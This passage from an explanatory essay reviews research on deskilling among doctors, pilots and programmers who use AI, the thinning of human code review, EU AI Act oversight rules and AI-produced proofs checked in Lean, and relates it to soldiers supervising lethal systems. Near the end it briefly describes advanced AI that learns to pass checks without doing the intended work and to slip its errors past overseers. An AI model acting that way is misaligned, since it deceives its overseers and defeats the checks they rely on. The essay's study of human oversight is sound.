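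This is the medical version of the claim that supervisors are "differently skilled, not de-skilled", and it has the same weakness. Van de Sande and colleagues write that the Polish study shows reallocation already happening, but the study shows only that detection fell. Nobody measured whether the doctors had become better at anything else. In their reply to the letter, Budzyń and two colleagues described their work as a way to generate hypotheses rather than a definitive finding.

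### Later results from Norway and Japan

The main follow-up of 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues), did not find the same fall. It tracked 13 Norwegian doctors through more than 5,000 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Neither change was statistically significant.

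Pedersen and colleagues note that when researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade after doctors stop using AI. If so, a habit of relying on prompts would explain the Polish result better than a lasting loss of ability.

However, alternating between working with and without AI does not always harm doctors' skills. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Kudo, Ide and colleagues studied a Japanese hospital that had AI in half its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. The doctors worked in both kinds of room, and their detection without AI did not decline. Those who started with high detection rates improved. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the researchers suggest that these doctors may have carried over skill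 gained from working with AI, though they accept that their study design makes this hard to establish. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors also improve with experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

The Norwegian result is less reassuring than it looks. AI barely changed what the experienced doctors found, and some doctors in the study disliked its sound signal. If they paid little attention to the AI, they had little chance to become dependent on it. The result is also compatible with a fair amount of harm, since the confidence interval extends to a drop in the experienced doctors' rate from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the drop in Poland.

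*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, said in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) that researchers need to confirm the effect and that there is "no established solution" to it. The Polish result is a good reason for hospitals to monitor how doctors perform without AI, but it does not establish that using AI erodes experienced doctors' skills.

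### Doctors who learned from the machine

Beginners may have more to gain. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six doctors in Kraków who had just learned to perform colonoscopies, three with AI and three without. In the first 1,000 examinations that each doctor then performed alone, all without AI, those who had trained with it found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found flat growths, which are easy to miss, in 12.5% of patients, compared with 7.1%.

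Orzeszko and colleagues think the AI's false alarms may have helped. A trainee who has to check each alarm gets used to looking closely, and may keep doing so when the alarms stop. The AI-trained doctors did inspect the bowel for about a minute longer, though inspection times were missing for 38% of patients.

The study covered 6,000 patients but only six doctors, who had different mentors and were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of training. Even if each of the three AI-trained doctors had outperformed all three others, that would happen by chance one time in 20. The AI-trained doctors may simply have been more talented or had better teachers.

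With AI, the share of examinations in which the Norwegian beginners found a polyp rose from 31.9% to 39.5%. It was 36.3% after the researchers removed the AI, but by then the beginners were seeing older patients, who have more polyps. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers found that the beginners were doing about as well as at the start. The AI seems to have helped them find polyps without teaching them much, though some did so few examinations in the last phase that the study could have missed a modest gain in skill.

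There is better evidence of learning when AI acts as a tutor. In a randomised trial that Fazlollahi, Del Maestro and colleagues (2021) summarised in *Selected abstracts from the 2021 simulation summit*, medical students removed virtual brain tumours in a simulator. A program gave one group feedback on five practice attempts, and all the students then performed a more realistic operation. According to the full report of the trial, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, the feedback improved that group's performance, and the improvement carried over to the realistic operation. Of the 23 students taught by the AI, 22 said they would prefer to learn from both AI and a human expert.

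The amount of practice may also matter. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, a review, describes medical students who became better at spotting hip fractures on X-rays after training with AI on 100 cases. Another group trained with AI on only 15 chest X-ray cases and did no better than students without it. The chest program was also less accurate because it had more kinds of problem to find.

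### Which part the machine does, and when it helps

A machine can take over the movements a job requires, the thinking, or both. The 747 pilots kept most of their ability to handle the controls, which they had once practised until it was automatic, but they struggled to follow the flight and work out what had gone wrong. If soldiers are similar, the soldier at the fence has handed over the part of a sentry's work that depends on the skills more easily lost. After years at a screen, she might still shoot accurately but be slow to work out what a stranger is doing. The analogy is limited, because recognising a frightened man is not much like finding a position on a chart.

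The timing of the help may also matter. Lenharo describes a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers completed a coding task and then took a quiz on what they had learned. Those who had used an AI assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the rest, and did particularly badly on questions about finding errors. The assistant could help them through the task before they understood it. By contrast, the surgical tutor commented on what students had already tried, and the trainees in Kraków had to check each alarm themselves. These studies differ in many other ways, but they support letting trainees judge a scene before the software does.

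People also need regular work without the machine. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods with the AI off, in routine work or in simulation, and track doctors' results separately with and without it.

Practicing without AI on real patients puts some of them at risk. Suppose doctors find an adenoma in 25% of patients with AI and in 22% without it. If a hospital switches the AI off for 100 of every 1,000 patients, about three people will go home with an adenoma that the doctor would have found with it. The hospital might accept this if its AI often breaks down, but it would do better to use recorded examinations where it can. An army has even more reason to use recordings, because a mistake during live practice could kill someone within seconds.

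### Losing a skill and never learning it

Casner and colleagues warn that their fairly encouraging findings about hand-flying depend on pilots having mastered it in the first place. If airlines cut back on teaching it, the next generation may never master it. *From de-skilling to up-skilling*, an opinion article, raises the same concern about young doctors, who may never acquire some clinical skills if they rely too heavily on AI.

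Testing the same people before and after automation can miss this kind of loss. Suppose a hospital's older doctors found adenomas in 28% of patients before it bought AI and now find them in 26% when the AI is off. Its newest doctors, who have always had AI, have found them in 20% with the AI off ever since they arrived. A study that followed each doctor over time would show a small decline among the older doctors and none among the newest. Once the older doctors retire, the hospital's unaided detection rate will have fallen from 28% to 20%, even though no doctor's rate fell by more than two percentage points.

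Vallor has this kind of worry about supervisors who have never made the decisions they check. To test it, an army would have to compare new supervisors with earlier soldiers at the same stage of their careers, as Orzeszko and colleagues did with the two groups of new doctors. Their result also shows that people who learn with a machine do not always end up worse than those who learned without it.

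Sometimes the missing skill turns out not to matter. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried because younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery did not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they do not need to, because surgeons can now treat many of those complications without open surgery.

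An army could reasonably hope for the same with purely technical skills, such as estimating range by eye. But Chehade's example depends on a new technique that solved the problem the old skill was for. A supervisor's judgment is for the cases that the weapon gets wrong, so it becomes unnecessary only if those cases become very rare or stop mattering. In Chehade's example, patients also bore the risk while their surgeons could not yet open an abdomen.

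### What a detection rate cannot show about character

Pilots and doctors usually find out whether they were right sooner than soldiers do. A simulator records an altitude error at once, and a laboratory can confirm whether a growth was an adenoma. But a doctor who misses a growth may not find out until the patient develops cancer years later. If experts can lose skill even in jobs with fairly frequent feedback, soldiers who seldom get feedback may be at greater risk, though nobody has tested this.

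The pilots and doctors were also answering questions with agreed answers, such as whether an altimeter was right or a growth was an adenoma. A supervisor must sometimes decide whether an attack is worth the danger to a family next door, and no test can confirm afterwards that she decided correctly.

None of these studies measured character. A doctor whose detection rate falls from 28% to 22% may care about her patients as much as ever, and one who reaches 35% may be motivated by a bonus. The extra minute that the AI-trained doctors in Kraków spent looking is more suggestive, because it resembles diligence and they seem to have acquired it by habituation. But the extra time alone doesn't show whether a doctor looked longer out of concern for the patient or because the alarms had trained her to.

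The studies did not test courage either. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University of London, told the Science Media Centre that medical experts, too, may find it less risky to agree with AI than to overrule it. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done with the AI off, so the doctors had no recommendation to overrule.

The Norwegian researchers came closest to having data on how doctors treated their patients. Norway's colonoscopy registry collects patients' reports of how much pain they felt, and a doctor who watches only for the AI's boxes might be slower to notice that a patient is in pain. Pedersen and colleagues left pain out of their analysis because fewer than half the patients had returned the form. With more replies, researchers could check whether patients reported more pain after their doctors began using AI. That would still not measure compassion, since a kind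 doctor can be clumsy, but it would show whether doctors' attention to the AI had left patients worse off.

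## People who oversee advanced AI: whether the military question carries over

Software engineers now spend much of their time checking code that AI has written. Like Vallor's supervisors, they may lose the skills they need for checking because AI does the work that taught them those skills. They are also easier to study than soldiers, since researchers can count what they approve and test what they know.

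### The paradox of supervision

In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers about working with its model, Claude, and interviewed 53 of them. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a "paradox of supervision": using Claude well means supervising it, which takes the coding skills that people may lose by relying on it too much. One engineer worried less about being unable to code alone than about being unable to use AI safely.

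A security engineer recalled that Claude once proposed something "really smart in the dangerous way", as a talented junior engineer might. It took experience to see the danger. A senior engineer who had learned to program "the hard way" already knew what a good answer looked like, but would have worried more early in their career. Another missed the questions junior colleagues used to ask, but thought they now learned faster from Claude.

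Some engineers weren't worried about losing skills. One admitted to having lost some but expected to recover them if they were ever needed. Another said that the fear of "getting rusty" assumes that programming will go back to the way it was. That is a good answer to the fear of having to write code by hand again, but it doesn't show that a rusty engineer can still recognise a dangerous proposal.

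The survey records what engineers believed about their skills, but nobody tested those skills. Their answers were not anonymous, and their employer sells Claude. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input also rose from about 10 to 21 on average, so engineers had fewer occasions to step in.

### What programmers learn with AI help

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested programmers' skills directly. Programmers who had used an AI assistant for a coding task did worse on a quiz afterwards than those who had worked without it. The task involved a code library that was new to all the participants. The assistant could write the whole solution, but its users were not significantly faster. Those without it made more mistakes and had to fix them, which probably explains why they did better on questions about finding errors.

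Quiz scores also varied among the assistant's users. Four people who left all the coding to it averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts, and fixed their own errors, averaged 65%. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the high scorers may have been better programmers to begin with. But if the pattern holds, how much a supervisor learns depends partly on a trait of character, her desire to understand what the machine has done.

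In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 12 of 29 students who had used AI could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted when researchers asked them again later, compared with one of the 26 who had worked without AI. This is not surprising if the AI wrote the code, but it matters for anyone who has to answer for the code afterwards.

A study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), found that people's results with AI overstated what they could later do alone. Those who had asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, while those who had not asked solved 3.86. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. Even so, a manager who judged staff only by their results with AI would overestimate their skills.

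In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), by contrast, students gained about a quarter more from a study session when they had access to AI, as measured by a test they took without it. A smaller benefit remained a week later. Some students broke the test's rules, and excluding them reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

The kind of help people ask for may explain some of the disagreement. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an overview, describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved people's immediate results but harmed their later unaided work. The harm was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. The soldier at the fence can't choose between the two, because the weapon shows her an answer before she asks for help.

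Selection can also hide a loss of skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Skill grew more slowly among users whose records suggested that AI was replacing practice, except among those who had made the teams for two elite contests. One explanation is that contests that forbid AI admit only people who have kept learning. An army that tested its supervisors without the machine might likewise find some good ones, even if the job was making most supervisors worse.

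### Twice the code and thinner review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. By April 2026, ten months later, the average developer was proposing 44 code changes a month, up from 21. The share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise.

Human reviewers did not keep up with the company's proposed changes, which roughly tripled in number while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human commented on in writing fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

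For every 100 proposals in early 2025, there were about 310 a year later. The number with no human review grew faster than their share of the total, from about 11 to about 99. AI reviewers covered much of that increase.

He and his colleagues interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also warn that counting reverted changes misses many defects and hard-to-maintain code. The stable count also doesn't show that the human reviewers stayed competent. If the AI wrote good code, or if AI reviewers caught its errors, careless human approval would have done little visible harm. Similarly, a soldier who approves everything will have a good record in a week when the system makes no errors.

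The people who build AI may also be reviewing less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations with AI projects and found that human review tended to decline as signs of automation increased. The review rate for changes with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower than for other changes. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very productive people account for much of it.

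Human reviewers now often use AI themselves. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers had used it to understand a change or guide their review, and 25% had used it to decide which parts of a change deserved attention. A good explanation can teach a reviewer something, but if the same model wrote the code, the code and the explanation may contain the same mistake, and the reviewer may take the explanation as confirmation that the code is correct.

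### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
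- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override it;
- interrupt it so that it stops safely.

Article 14 lists abilities that resemble the supervisory virtues drawn from Wood and Rebera, but it mainly concerns what a company must make possible. An engineer can build a stop button without giving anyone the judgment to know when to press it. Article 14 also doesn't require testing whether overseers still have these abilities after a year of agreeing with the machine.

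The rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, is stricter. Two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do serious harm.

None of this applies yet. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines, according to the law firm Cooley. Under the amended *Article 113*, the high-risk rules apply to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in certain regulated products from 2 August 2028.

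Article 14 will not help the soldier at the fence even then. The Act, as quoted on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. Recital 24, in the Act's explanatory preamble, justifies the military exclusion partly on the ground that international law governs defence.

### Relying on a proof that nobody could find

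Vallor argues that a person fit to overrule a decision must have learned to make decisions of the same or a similar kind. Mathematics now has a clear counterexample. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a computer checks every step of a formal proof down to the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians most often use the program Lean for this.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 450 days. Yet a person who could never have found the proof can rely on it, because the proof checker Lean will reject it if any step is invalid.

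The person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of at least 3. Lean accepts the attempt as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mathematician who knows Lean would notice this mistake, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions, where mistakes can be harder to spot.

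A formal proof may also differ from the argument it accompanies. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that an AI translating a written proof into Lean can change its meaning to get something that Lean accepts. Lean would then have checked only the translation, not the written argument.

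So the overseer needs less skill than Vallor requires. She must be able to tell whether the formal statement means what people intended, even if she could not prove the statement. She may have learned this by doing mathematics, so the next generation will still need some practice in mathematics.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that the proof checker Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He is right that believing a result differs from understanding it. But people can examine Lean and rerun its checks, so those checks deserve more trust than an AI's unsupported claim.

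On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. De Toffoli and Duede then argued in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight. If they are right, mathematicians could lose something valuable even when every result is correct, much as Vallor thinks the world would lose something if flawless weapons replaced soldiers' moral skill.

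### Whether lethal decisions have a comparable check

A program can check some parts of a lethal decision. For example, it can confirm that a target's coordinates are not on a list of hospitals, or that a weapon cannot fire beyond a certain line. Supervisors can rely on such checks even if they have never chosen a target themselves.

But proof checking works because mathematicians have exact rules for what counts as a valid step, and because following a proof is much easier than finding one. Nobody has exact rules for what makes the man at the fence a threat, so the soldier checking the weapon's answer has to look at him and judge what he is doing, as a sentry would. Similarly, an officer checking whether destroying an ammunition store is worth the danger to a clinic next door has to weigh the same things as the officer who proposed the attack.

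A lethal decision also depends on facts that may be wrong. Suppose engineers had correctly proved that a targeting program would recommend only buildings that its database listed as military. The proof would not have made the children at the school in Minab any safer, because the out-of-date database still listed the school as military.

Independent evidence is the closest substitute. Petrov did not need to know how to build a radar to see that the ground radars showed nothing, and the soldier at the fence could ask a nearby guard whether the man was carrying anything. But such evidence can be wrong, and someone has to decide what to do when it conflicts with the machine's output. So Vallor's premise is wrong as a general rule about supervision, but it remains plausible for close lethal decisions, where checking a decision takes the same judgment as making it.

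Programming falls between these cases. One Anthropic engineer found Claude best for work where "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". A programmer can test whether a web page loads without knowing how to build it. But a test covers only what somebody thought to test, and the security engineer had to recognise a danger in a proposal that looked clever.

### Which lessons carry over

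The three kinds of overseer differ in other ways that affect how well they can do the job and learn from it.

| | Mathematician relying on Lean | Programmer reviewing AI code | Soldier watching the fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | She can wait for weeks | She usually has hours, but the queue keeps growing | She has seconds |
| Secrecy | Others can often download the proof and check it | Colleagues can read the code | Few people may ever see the video |
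| Adversary | Usually none | Hackers may look for flaws she missed | An attacker may pretend to be harmless |
| Undoing a mistake | The author can withdraw the paper | She can usually undo the change, but not a leak of private data | Nobody can bring the man back |

Advanced AI adds a difficulty that the Patriot crews did not face, because their software had not learned to get its mistakes past them. An AI system trained to pass a check may find a way to pass without doing the intended work, as Bastounis and colleagues fear with translated proofs. Its overseers therefore need practice at finding convincing errors as well as ordinary faults.

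These differences make military supervision a poor test of whether overseers of AI in general can stay competent. Even if soldiers with a few seconds and little feedback lose their judgment, programmers with time, tests and colleagues might keep theirs. Evidence about programmers is more useful for predicting how soldiers will fare. If programmers lose the ability to find errors despite these advantages, armies have reason to expect trouble among soldiers who lack them, though the skills differ.

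The lessons about organising work carry over more easily. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the depth of review as well as for output, and decide in advance which changes may skip human review. An army could similarly limit how many weapons one person watches, and decide which attacks always need careful examination. To stay sharp, some of Anthropic's engineers occasionally do tasks they know Claude could do. Soldiers could practise in the same way by judging recorded scenes themselves.

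Honesty carries over too. A programmer who approves a change without reading it leaves a record that a human reviewed it, and colleagues may rely on that record. A staff officer who approves a target after a glance does the same. Both need to be willing to say "I have not checked this" and to have a superior who will give them time to check.

Companies could learn a lot about who can still find faults by planting errors in AI-written code and comparing reviewers who still write some code themselves with those who have stopped. They could test thousands of people and remove the errors before any customer saw them. They would learn much less about mercy, because a programmer reviewing code seldom has to decide whether to spare anyone.
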